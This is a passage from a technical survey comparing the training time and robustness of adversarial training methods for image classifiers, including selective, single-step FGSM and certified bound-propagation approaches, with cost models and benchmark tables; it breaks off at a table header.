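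Zhang and colleagues also used YOPO-5-3 to train the WideResNet-34 from their PGD timings. Training took 476 minutes, compared with 2,713 for ten-step PGD training, and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 47.98%, compared with 47.04%. That is a speedup of 5.7, but the PGD run lasted 105 epochs and the YOPO run only 40. Each epoch took 11.9 minutes instead of 25.8, a speedup of 2.2, as expected from running five full passes per batch instead of 11. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the shorter run. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it uses every parameter gradient, but they give no result for this network after 40 epochs of PGD training.

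A second experiment avoids the problem. It combined YOPO with TRADES on a smaller ResNet-18 and trained every network for 105 epochs. Ordinary ten-step TRADES took 633 minutes, and YOPO with $m=3$ and $n=4$ took 259, a speedup of 2.4. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 44.50% for TRADES and 46.13% with YOPO. With only two full passes, the time fell to 218 minutes, but accuracy under attack fell to 42.48%.

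Free training was much slower in the YOPO paper's WideResNet comparison than in its original paper. With $m=8$ it took 667 minutes, 2.9 times as long as the standard run, and reached 47.00% robust accuracy. The comparison used the published code for Free training, so software differences may explain part of the gap, and the standard run may have made fewer updates. Shafahi and colleagues later matched YOPO's robustness with the same network and batch size, reaching 48.03% with $m=10$.

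### The predicted cost of attacking a fraction of each batch

Selective methods keep the full $K$-step attack but use it on fewer images. This can work because robustness transfers to examples that are never attacked during training. *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes but attacked only the cat images. Robust accuracy on the other nine classes rose from almost zero to 37.8%. Attacking only cars raised it to 17.1%. Attacking a fixed half of the training images recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

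To predict the cost, suppose the program attacks a fraction $p$ of each batch and then updates the network on the whole batch, with the attacked images in their perturbed form. If computing time is proportional to the number of images, and a full attack step takes as long as a standard update, each of the $K$ steps takes $p$ times as long as an update. The final update takes as long as before, so

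$$\text{slowdown} = 1 + pK, \qquad \text{speedup over full PGD} = \frac{1+K}{1+pK}.$$

Papers on selective training sometimes claim a speedup of $1/p$. This is too high for any $p<1$, because attacking fewer examples shortens the attack but not the update. With $K=10$, the formula $(K+1)/(pK+1)$ gives a speedup of 3.1 instead of 4 at $p=0.25$, and 5.5 instead of 10 at $p=0.1$. The speedup can't exceed $K+1$, however few images the program attacks.

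Choosing which images to attack also takes time. If this takes $c$ times as long as a standard update, the slowdown becomes $1+c+pK$. Losch and colleagues rank images by how uncertain a standard network is about them, averaged over its training, so they first have to train that network. With their seven attack steps and $p=0.5$, the formula gives a slowdown of 4.5 before counting this extra training, compared with 8 for full PGD. If the standard run has as many updates as the robust one, the slowdown rises to 5.5 and the speedup over full PGD drops from 1.8 to 1.5.

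*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) instead runs a simple attack on every training image and uses adversarial training only on the vulnerable ones. It claims training 2 to 3.5 times faster with comparable robustness. With ten attack steps, the formula gives a speedup of 2 if the program attacks 45% of the images and about 3.5 if it attacks 21%, excluding the time for the initial attack.

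### Measured savings

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, select images near the network's decision boundary. They score each image by its margin, the difference between the network's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class, and are more likely to choose images with small margins. They attack a quarter of each batch with ten PGD steps.

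Their loss includes the whole unperturbed batch plus perturbed copies of the attacked quarter. The update therefore takes about $1+p$ times as long as a standard one, and the predicted slowdown is $1.25+2.5=3.75$. The slowdown for full PGD is 11, so the selective method should be 2.9 times as fast. Ye and colleagues state that computation falls by a factor of about $1/p$, which would be 4, and describe their measured CIFAR-10 result as "nearly a 2×" reduction. However, they report 255.62 minutes for full PGD and 198.53 for the selective method, a speedup of only 1.29.

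If the whole shortfall comes from the attack, each attack step on a quarter of the batch took about 70% as long as a step on the full batch. Zhan and colleagues found that this can happen when the GPU is underused. Slow selection code could have the same effect.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that a large margin at one point doesn't guarantee stable predictions nearby. Their method, AGAT, makes an altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of each image by operations such as flipping, shifting and erasing part of it, and measures how much the network's output changes:

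$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(\tilde{x})\rVert_2}{\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2 + \eta}$$

The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. AGAT attacks the images with the highest scores. Scoring takes two forward passes per image, or about two thirds of a gradient pass. With 20% of images selected and $K=10$, the predicted slowdown is $1+0.67+2=3.7$ and the predicted speedup over full PGD is 3.0.

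They timed a ResNet-18 variant on one L40S GPU. Their comparison includes IDS (Informed Data Selection), an older method that attacks the whole batch first and only then chooses which images to use for the update:

| Minutes of training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.25 | 8.07 | 64.68 |
| Full PGD | 18.73 | 36.63 | 230.21 |
| IDS, 20% | 24.18 | 23.97 | 247.51 |
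| AGAT, 20% | 16.13 | 15.95 | 114.03 |
| Speedup of AGAT over full PGD | 1.16 | 2.30 | 2.02 |

The CIFAR-100 result looks fairly close to the prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 column. Both data sets have 50,000 training images of the same size, so an epoch should take about the same time on either. AGAT and IDS take equally long on both, but standard training takes 2.5 times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and full PGD takes twice as long. The most likely reason is that standard training and full PGD ran for more epochs on CIFAR-100, but Asante and colleagues don't give the number of epochs for any run.

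The IDS times also suggest that the runs differed in length. IDS attacks every image, so it should save almost no time over full PGD. It is slower than full PGD on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but appears to be 1.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. The drop from 36.63 to 15.95 minutes with AGAT may therefore largely reflect a difference in run length. The CIFAR-10 speedup of 1.16 is probably closer to the saving per batch.

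AGAT's training time also barely depends on how many images it attacks. At $K=10$, attacking 30% of the images instead of 20% should add one standard update per batch, or about 3 minutes on CIFAR-10, but it added only 0.2 minutes. Most of the attack time on this GPU seems to be fixed overhead, so attacking fewer images saves little time.

### Robustness of the selective methods

Both papers report higher robust accuracy than full PGD training on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

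| Experiment | Test attack | Full PGD | Selected images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, margin, 25% | 40-step PGD | 38.02% | 40.25% | 30.23% |
| Asante and colleagues, AGAT, 20% | 50-step PGD | 36.09% | 38.49% | 31.95% |
| Asante and colleagues, margin, 20% | 50-step PGD | 36.09% | 31.92% | 31.95% |

When Asante and colleagues ran the margin method, it gave no more robustness than attacking random images and took 99.94 minutes, over five times as long as full PGD. Selection alone shouldn't take anywhere near that long, because computing a margin requires only the network's ordinary output. The code or the number of epochs must have differed.

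The attack that Ye and colleagues used in the original test may also have been too weak, which would inflate all their scores. Their undefended network scored 11.55% under 40-step PGD, while the undefended networks of Shafahi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Asante and colleagues all scored 0.00% under PGD at the same budget.

On CIFAR-100, AGAT scored 18.27% under 50-step PGD, compared with 14.21% for full PGD training. But the full PGD baselines are low on both CIFAR data sets. On CIFAR-10, Asante and colleagues' baseline scored 36.09%, while Zhan and colleagues reached 46.72% with a similar ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, a harder test. AGAT may simply learn faster in a short run, and its advantage could shrink or disappear with longer training.

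The claim that attacking half the images is enough has better support than the claims for 20% or 25%, because Losch and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, mainly with an $\ell_2$ budget. Ye and colleagues mention AutoAttack in their experimental setup but report no scores for it, and Asante and colleagues tested only with PGD.

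## Single-step adversarial training in a controlled benchmark

Unlike selective methods, single-step training attacks every image in the batch, but it takes only one attack step, so its predicted slowdown is 2. Until 2020 most researchers considered it too weak, because networks trained with FGSM usually failed against PGD. Starting the attack from a random point changed that, and many variants followed. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark times more than twenty fast methods and baselines in one code base, making it the best available comparison of single-step methods.

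### FGSM with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out to explain why Free training withstands PGD when ordinary FGSM training doesn't. Free training carries the perturbation over from the previous batch, so they suspected that starting from a non-zero perturbation was what mattered. Their version of FGSM starts from a random point in the budget, takes one step and clips the result:

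$$\eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d, \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values, and the step size $\alpha$ is $1.25\epsilon$. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, the network scored 0.00% when trained with ordinary FGSM and 46.06% when trained with the random start.

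Their best-known result is a network that reaches 45% robust accuracy after about 6 minutes of training. On the same hardware, the original PGD code of Mądry and colleagues took 83 hours. Most of this difference comes from changes that also speed up PGD training:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $K=7$, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
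| Free, $m=8$, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, $K=7$, fast schedule | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, $m=8$, fast schedule | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with random start, fast schedule | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

The fast schedule raises the learning rate steadily from zero to a maximum and then lowers it back to zero, which lets the network converge in far fewer epochs. Wong and colleagues also used mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Together with a smaller network, these changes made PGD training 284 times faster. Replacing PGD with FGSM sped up training by a further factor of only 2.8.

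The factor of 284 is the product of 20.5 times fewer epochs and 13.9 times less time per epoch. Mixed precision probably accounts for little of the 13.9, since it shortened FGSM training on ImageNet by only 17%, so the smaller network and different code must account for most of it. An FGSM epoch is 4.1 times faster than a PGD epoch, close to the predicted 4, but FGSM needed 15 epochs instead of 10, which reduces the overall speedup to 2.8.

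Wong and colleagues give no time for standard training, but their Free run provides an estimate. They count every replay of the data as an epoch, so a Free epoch has one gradient pass and one update per batch, like a standard epoch. If a standard epoch takes 13.1 seconds, as a Free epoch does, the slowdown is 1.9 for FGSM and 8.0 for seven-step PGD. With 391 batches per epoch, throughput is about 30 batches per second for standard training, 15 for FGSM and 3.7 for PGD.

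Wong and colleagues also claim that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published. But when Wong and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD on the fast schedule for 40 epochs, the network scored 50.69%, 4.6 points above their best FGSM result, and training took 69 minutes instead of 12.

### Catastrophic overfitting

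The 0.00% score of ordinary FGSM training is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes moderately robust at first, then loses all robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) examines a run in which this happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used for training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the network had improved.

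FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere inside the budget. To measure how far this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

A value of 1 means that the two gradients always point the same way. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A full step along the gradient at the image then no longer led to a high loss, so FGSM stopped producing useful adversarial examples. The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so the problem doesn't require a deep network. Setting one of the four filters to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

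The random start helps, but there is disagreement about why. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposes the network to a wider variety of perturbations, because plain FGSM always changes each pixel by the full $\epsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and pushing every perturbation out to the full $\epsilon$ in each pixel. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't necessary. They argue instead that the random start makes perturbations shorter on average:

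$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 = d\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}\right)$$

At $\alpha=1.25\epsilon$ the typical change per pixel is $0.89\epsilon$, or about 7 on the 0-to-255 scale, where $\epsilon$ is 8. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. Training with plain FGSM, with no random start and a step of 7, gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start. These runs were stopped before any collapse.

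The random start only shifts the collapse to larger budgets. In the 30-epoch runs, it worked up to a budget of 9 but scored 0% at 10. Longer training can also cause a collapse at a budget that is safe in a short run.

A collapse does not change throughput. Training still takes two gradient passes per batch, but the attack no longer works, so the network is effectively training on unmodified images. To catch this, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy dropped. The check adds less than 1% to the gradient passes of an FGSM epoch. With it, ordinary FGSM training reached 38.86% robust accuracy, well below the result with a random start.

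A check for collapse needs a strong enough attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps rose to 86% after a collapse, while ten-step PGD broke the same network.

### Repairs and what they cost

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposes N-FGSM, which adds no gradient passes. It draws the starting noise from a range twice as wide as the budget, takes an FGSM step of size $\epsilon$ from there and does not clip the result. Clipping after strong noise would remove much of the FGSM step and leave a mostly random perturbation. Without clipping, a pixel can change by up to $3\epsilon$ in training, beyond the test-time attacker's limit of $\epsilon$.

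N-FGSM's results count against the view that the random start works by shortening perturbations. Its perturbations are longer than those of FGSM with a random start, yet it avoided collapse at larger budgets, whereas FGSM with a random start already failed at a budget of 8 in tests by de Jorge and colleagues. They also found that the loss around each image stays smooth after N-FGSM training, much as it does with a fix called GradAlign. Keeping the loss close to linear seems to matter more than the length of the perturbation.

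Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which targets linearity directly by adding a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The penalty contains input gradients, so training requires differentiating through a backward pass. This made training about three times slower than FGSM on a V100 GPU. If FGSM has a slowdown of 2, GradAlign has one of about 6, the same as five-step PGD by the simple count. De Jorge and colleagues matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness using N-FGSM, with a third of the computation.

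Prior-guided methods, such as the FGSM-PGI method introduced in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), start the attack from perturbations found earlier in training. This better starting point can make one step almost as effective as several, but *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) points out that the old perturbations have to be stored. Storing one 32-bit number for every pixel value of every training image takes about 0.6 GB on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 GB on Tiny ImageNet. In the FastAT Benchmark, FGSM-PGI used 1.15 GB more than FGSM with a random start on CIFAR-10 and 14 GB more on Tiny ImageNet, equivalent to two or three such sets of perturbations. It also took 39% longer on CIFAR-10, partly because its loss compares the network's outputs at two perturbed versions of each image.

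Other fixes adjust the step size during training. Teymourian and colleagues describe one method that chooses the step size by reinforcement learning and another that sets it for each image based on how closely the starting noise matches the gradient.

### Timings in the FastAT Benchmark

Papers on these repairs use different networks, schedules and GPUs, so their timings are hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented the methods and trained each one three times, with different random seeds. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant, the PreActResNet-18, for Tiny ImageNet. Every run used 100 epochs, a batch size of 128, the same learning-rate schedule and no extra training data.

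They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation, leaving 49,000 for training. That makes 383 batches per epoch and about 38,300 in the whole run. Dividing by the training time gives the throughput:

| CIFAR-10 | Seconds | Batches per second | Peak memory (GB) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 1,902 | 20.1 | 1.39 | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 19.7 | 1.39 | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
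| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 21.0 | 1.95 | 48.64 ± 0.38% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 14.7 | 1.40 | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 6.8 | 2.01 | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| PGD-AT | 6,954 | 5.5 | 1.30 | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 7,027 | 5.5 | 1.39 | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

FGSM-RS is the random-start method of Wong and colleagues. FGSM-RS-CS modifies it to make training converge more smoothly, and LIET removes label information to prevent collapse. PGD-AT is ordinary PGD training. PGD-AT-WA adds weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters.

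Tiny ImageNet has 98,000 training images after validation images are removed, or about 76,600 batches in 100 epochs:

| Tiny ImageNet | Seconds | Batches per second | Peak memory (GB) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 8,129 | 9.4 | 4.56 | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 8,163 | 9.4 | 4.56 | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 10,000 | 7.7 | 6.64 | 18.74 ± 0.11% |
| LIET | 11,463 | 6.7 | 4.61 | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
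| GradAlign | 35,944 | 2.1 | 6.76 | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| PGD-AT | 28,575 | 2.7 | 4.47 | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 28,573 | 2.7 | 4.56 | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

On both data sets, N-FGSM is as fast as FGSM-RS, as expected from its two gradient passes, and more robust. GradAlign takes 3.0 times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, consistent with the original paper, but 4.4 times as long on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, it is also slower than PGD training and less robust than N-FGSM.

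LIET is 5.7 points more robust than PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 but half a point less robust than PGD-AT-WA, which adds weight averaging. Pan and Yao write that they used weight averaging for all methods, yet they list PGD training with and without it. FGSM-RS and N-FGSM use exactly as much memory as PGD-AT-WA on both data sets, and PGD-AT uses 0.09 GB less. PGD-AT is therefore probably the only row here without averaging, which would make PGD-AT-WA the fair comparison. Averaging adds about 1% to the training time on CIFAR-10 and nothing measurable on Tiny ImageNet.

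The published times may also include validation. Pan writes that every method in the benchmark runs ten-step PGD on the validation images after each epoch to choose which version of the network to keep. On CIFAR-10, that is 10 attack steps on 1,000 images, compared with two gradient passes on 49,000 images for an epoch of FGSM training. If the times include it, validation adds about 10% to the time for FGSM-RS but only about 2% to the time for ten-step PGD training. Without validation, FGSM-RS would train at about 22 batches per second and be about 4 times as fast as PGD-AT, rather than 3.7 times. Validating both the current and the averaged weights would double the correction.

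### The Pareto front

Pan and Yao summarise the trade-off with a Pareto front, the set of methods for which no other method is both faster and more robust. On CIFAR-10, their training times and AutoAttack scores place FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT and PGD-AT-WA on the front. FGSM-UAP starts the attack from a perturbation shared by many images, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. PGD-AT-WA's robust accuracy is 0.5 points higher than LIET's, but it takes 2.7 times as long to train.

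The front on Tiny ImageNet has six methods. It excludes PGD-AT-WA because LIET scores 0.11 points higher and takes 40% of the training time. The score gap is smaller than the spread between seeds, so the two are best regarded as equally robust.

Small differences in training time can also put a poor method on the front. Plain FGSM training, with a robust accuracy of 14.87%, is on the Tiny ImageNet front only because it finished 54 seconds before N-FGSM, which scored 18.79%, in a run of more than two hours. Saving less than 1% of the training time does not justify losing almost four points of robust accuracy.

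The timings aren't precise enough to distinguish methods that differ only slightly in speed. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images of the same size, so a method should take about the same time on both. But LIET took 2,605 seconds on one and 2,344 on the other, and FGSM-RS took 1,902 and 2,066. Pan and Yao give no spread for the times, but differences of about 10% between near-identical runs seem to be normal on the CIFAR data sets. FGSM-RS-CS may well have been fastest on CIFAR-10 by chance, because it took 23% longer than FGSM-RS on Tiny ImageNet.

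A method that ranks well on one data set may rank poorly on another. NuAT scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10, the highest of the single-step methods, but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny ImageNet. LIET scored 26.64% and 19.88% on those two data sets. Shared settings make the comparison fair in one sense, but they can suit some methods better than others. Pan co-wrote the papers that introduced LIET and FGSM-UAP, so an independent run of the benchmark would make the good results for those two methods more convincing.

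### Spread between seeds

An average over three seeds can hide a failed run. ELLE, which penalises departures from local linearity, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. ELLE averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD, so PGD evidently missed much of the failure that AutoAttack found.

FGSM-RS averaged 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33, which would fit two runs near 46% and one near 37%. A run in which the network collapsed need not score near zero, because Pan and Yao keep the version with the best validation score, which is usually one from before the collapse. If the collapse came early, that version had received only part of the planned training.

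Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 0.30. When Pan repeated this setting with three seeds, every run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The spread is small because the method fails at about the same time in every run. The published time of 1,996 seconds covers all 100 epochs, so roughly four fifths of it was spent on training after the collapse.

Pan saved the network every 100 batches to see what changes during a collapse. Between two consecutive saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The robustness of the running average of the weights stayed at 44 to 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed at least about 70% of the robustness. Since the loss hardly changes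 along this line, minimising it does little to move the weights back.

His repair resets the weights to their running average whenever the validation score drops too far. It works only with a suitable training loss, and with plain FGSM the averaged weights eventually collapse too. The loss he uses compares outputs on clean and perturbed images and needs three forward passes per update. Counting a forward pass as one unit, an update takes about 8 units, compared with 5 for FGSM and 3 for standard training, which gives a predicted slowdown of about 2.7 times. The reset takes almost no time, but it depends on the validation attack, so the training time has to include that attack.

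Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them. The average AutoAttack score with resets was 50.45 ± 0.20% over four seeds, practically the same as PGD-AT-WA. On CIFAR-100 he reports 27.15%, slightly above the 26.90% of PGD-AT-WA, with roughly half the compute. Pan took all the baselines from the released benchmark results rather than retraining them.

### Estimating the missing standard-training row

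The benchmark ranks defences by training time but doesn't give their slowdown, because standard training is missing from the published tables and from the fifteen methods listed on Pan and Yao's project page. Free training can't substitute for it in this benchmark, although it could in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Here it took 1,979 seconds on CIFAR-10, about as long as FGSM-RS, so it must have made more than one gradient pass per batch in a 100-epoch run.

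The linear cost model gives a rough estimate. Let $a$ be the time of a standard update, including weight averaging, and $b$ the time of an attack step. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS took 49.7 milliseconds per batch and PGD-AT-WA took 183.5, so

$$a + b = 49.7, \qquad a + Kb = 183.5.$$

Pan and Yao don't state how many steps their PGD training used. The two most common choices give noticeably different answers:

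| Assumed attack steps in PGD training | Standard training, batches per second | Slowdown of FGSM-RS | Slowdown of PGD-AT-WA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K=7$ | 37 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| $K=10$ | 29 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

If the times include validation, $a$ includes it too, and the true slowdowns are somewhat higher. Pan and Yao don't name the GPU, so nobody can obtain the missing standard-training time by running it on the same GPU model. On either assumption, a standard run of 100 epochs would have taken them only about 17 to 22 minutes per seed.

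## Certified training by propagating bounds

Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the loss, and its slowdown depends on the method used to compute that bound. The fastest method takes a little over twice as long per update as standard training, while one that gives a tighter bound can take a hundred times as long or more.

### From layer bounds to a bound on the loss

The program starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget. From these ranges it computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the first layer, then uses those to compute limits for the second layer, and so on up to the class scores $z$.

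What matters at the end is the margin $m_i = z_y - z_i$ between the correct class $y$ and each other class $i$. Let $\underline{m}_i$ be a lower limit on this margin. If every $\underline{m}_i$ is positive, no perturbation in the budget can change the predicted class, which certifies the image. The same limits bound the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)$$

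The right-hand side depends on the parameters through ordinary arithmetic, so the trainer can minimise it by gradient descent without running an attack.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get the limits is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned into a practical training method. It describes each layer's possible values by a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ changes them to

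$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The limits are $\mu'-r'$ and $\mu'+r'$. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the program simply applies it to both limits.

Take an image of two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, a budget of 0.1 per pixel, and the layer

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&-3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

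The new centre is $(0.8, -0.1)$ and the new radius is $(0.3, 0.4)$. The first unit therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the second between −0.5 and 0.3. After the ReLU, the ranges are 0.5 to 1.1 and 0 to 0.3.

Suppose there are two classes, and the margin is the first unit minus twice the second. Its lower limit is $0.5 - 2\times 0.3 = -0.1$, so IBP can't certify the image. Yet the lowest margin that any allowed perturbation achieves is 0.5. The first unit reaches its minimum when both pixels are 0.5, and the second reaches its maximum when they are 0.7 and 0.3. The pixels can't take both pairs of values at once, but IBP combines the two extremes anyway. The loss is 0.37 on the original image and 0.47 at the true worst case, but the IBP bound is 0.74.

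Training can remove much of this slack, because the network adapts to the bound. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The IBP bound gave a worst-case error of 68.44%, and a far slower verifier based on exact optimisation only lowered it to 67.96%. At a budget of 2 the gap was wider, 55.88% against 49.98%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent leading certified training methods.

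Computing the bounds takes about two forward passes, one for the centres and one for the radii. If a forward pass is one unit of computation, the backward pass through both takes 4 more. The update therefore takes 6 units, compared with 3 for a standard update, so the predicted slowdown is a factor of 2. Gowal and colleagues also include the loss on the original image for much or all of training, which adds 3 units and raises the predicted slowdown to a factor of 3.

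They timed four methods on a small convolutional network with MNIST, using one Titan Xp GPU. The throughput column assumes 600 batches per epoch, as in their MNIST training runs:

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Batches per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.5 | 400 | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 | 171 | 2.3 |
| PGD, $K=7$ | 8.5 | 71 | 5.7 |
| COAP, 50 random projections | about 120 | 5 | about 80 |

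IBP's slowdown falls between the two predictions. The PGD slowdown matches $1+\tfrac{2}{3}K$, the value expected when attack steps skip the parameter gradients, although the times are too coarse to confirm an exact match. A certified method can be more than twice as fast per update as ordinary PGD training.

### The convex outer polytope

COAP, the slowest method in the table, gets tighter bounds by tracking how units depend on the same pixels. Wong and Kolter introduced it in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Some papers abbreviate it as CAP.

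The method replaces each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative with straight lines that enclose it. For an input $z$ between limits $l<0$ and $u>0$, the upper line is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

In the two-pixel example, the second unit has $l=-0.5$ and $u=0.3$, so its ReLU output is at most $0.375z+0.1875$. Substituting this into the margin and then writing both units in terms of the pixels gives

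$$m \ge 1.25x_1 + 1.25x_2 - 0.75.$$

Within the budget, the bound is lowest at pixel values of 0.5 and 0.3, where it equals 0.25. This is still below the true minimum of 0.5, but it is positive, so it certifies the image.

The lines require limits for every hidden unit before the program can bound the output. COAP finds these limits by treating each hidden unit as an output and working back from it to the pixels. For $L$ layers of $n$ units, a forward pass takes on the order of $Ln^2$ operations per image and COAP takes about $Ln$ times as many, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Since $Ln$ is roughly the number of hidden units, COAP on a network with 10,000 of them needs computation comparable to thousands of forward passes for each image.

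Wong and Kolter describe their objective as equivalent to a few passes through the network "with larger batch size". The extra computation comes from the larger batch, and they considered the method infeasible for ImageNet.

Wong, Schmidt and colleagues reduced the cost with random projections in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018). Once the ReLUs have become linear, a perturbation $\delta$ changes a hidden unit by $a^\top\delta$ for some vector $a$, and the largest possible change is

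$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} a^\top\delta = \epsilon\,\lVert a\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $a$. Finding $a$ for thousands of units takes most of the time. But if a vector $\rho$ contains independent random numbers from a standard Cauchy distribution, the median size of $a^\top\rho$ is exactly $\lVert a\rVert_1$. One pass of $\rho$ through the linearised layers gives $a^\top\rho$ for every unit in a layer. With 50 random vectors, the program can estimate all the sums from 50 such passes per layer, however many units the layer has. These are estimates, so a proof for the finished network still requires the exact calculation.

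Even with 50 projections, COAP took about 80 times as long as standard training in Gowal and colleagues' test. They could not scale it beyond their medium network, which has 47,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, but they trained a network with 230,000 hidden units using IBP.

Tighter bounds didn't always produce better networks. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, the best published COAP network had 21.78% certified and 28.67% standard accuracy, while Gowal and colleagues' IBP network had 32.04% and 49.49%. COAP did better at a budget of 2, with 53.89% certified accuracy against 50.02%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind constrain the weights too strongly at large budgets. In one of their MNIST tests, the weights of a COAP network stopped growing and then shrank as the budget increased, and the verified error rose.

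### CROWN-IBP and the number of classes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden units and the tighter linear bounds only for the output. The name comes from CROWN, an earlier verifier that uses linear bounds at every layer, much as COAP does. CROWN-IBP first makes the two IBP forward passes, then works back from each margin to the pixels, using the IBP bounds to set the linear bounds on the ReLUs.

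This replaces one backward calculation per hidden unit with one per margin. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins for each image, so the backward part takes about nine times as much computation as a forward pass. With 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, the factor rises to 199. Because the last layer is small and fully connected, the program can also use fast GPU operations for the convolutions in the backward part.

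Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured the total training time on RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. The letters in the table are their names for the networks:

| Network and data | IBP (seconds) | CROWN-IBP (seconds) | COAP, 50 projections (seconds) | CROWN-IBP relative to IBP | COAP relative to IBP |
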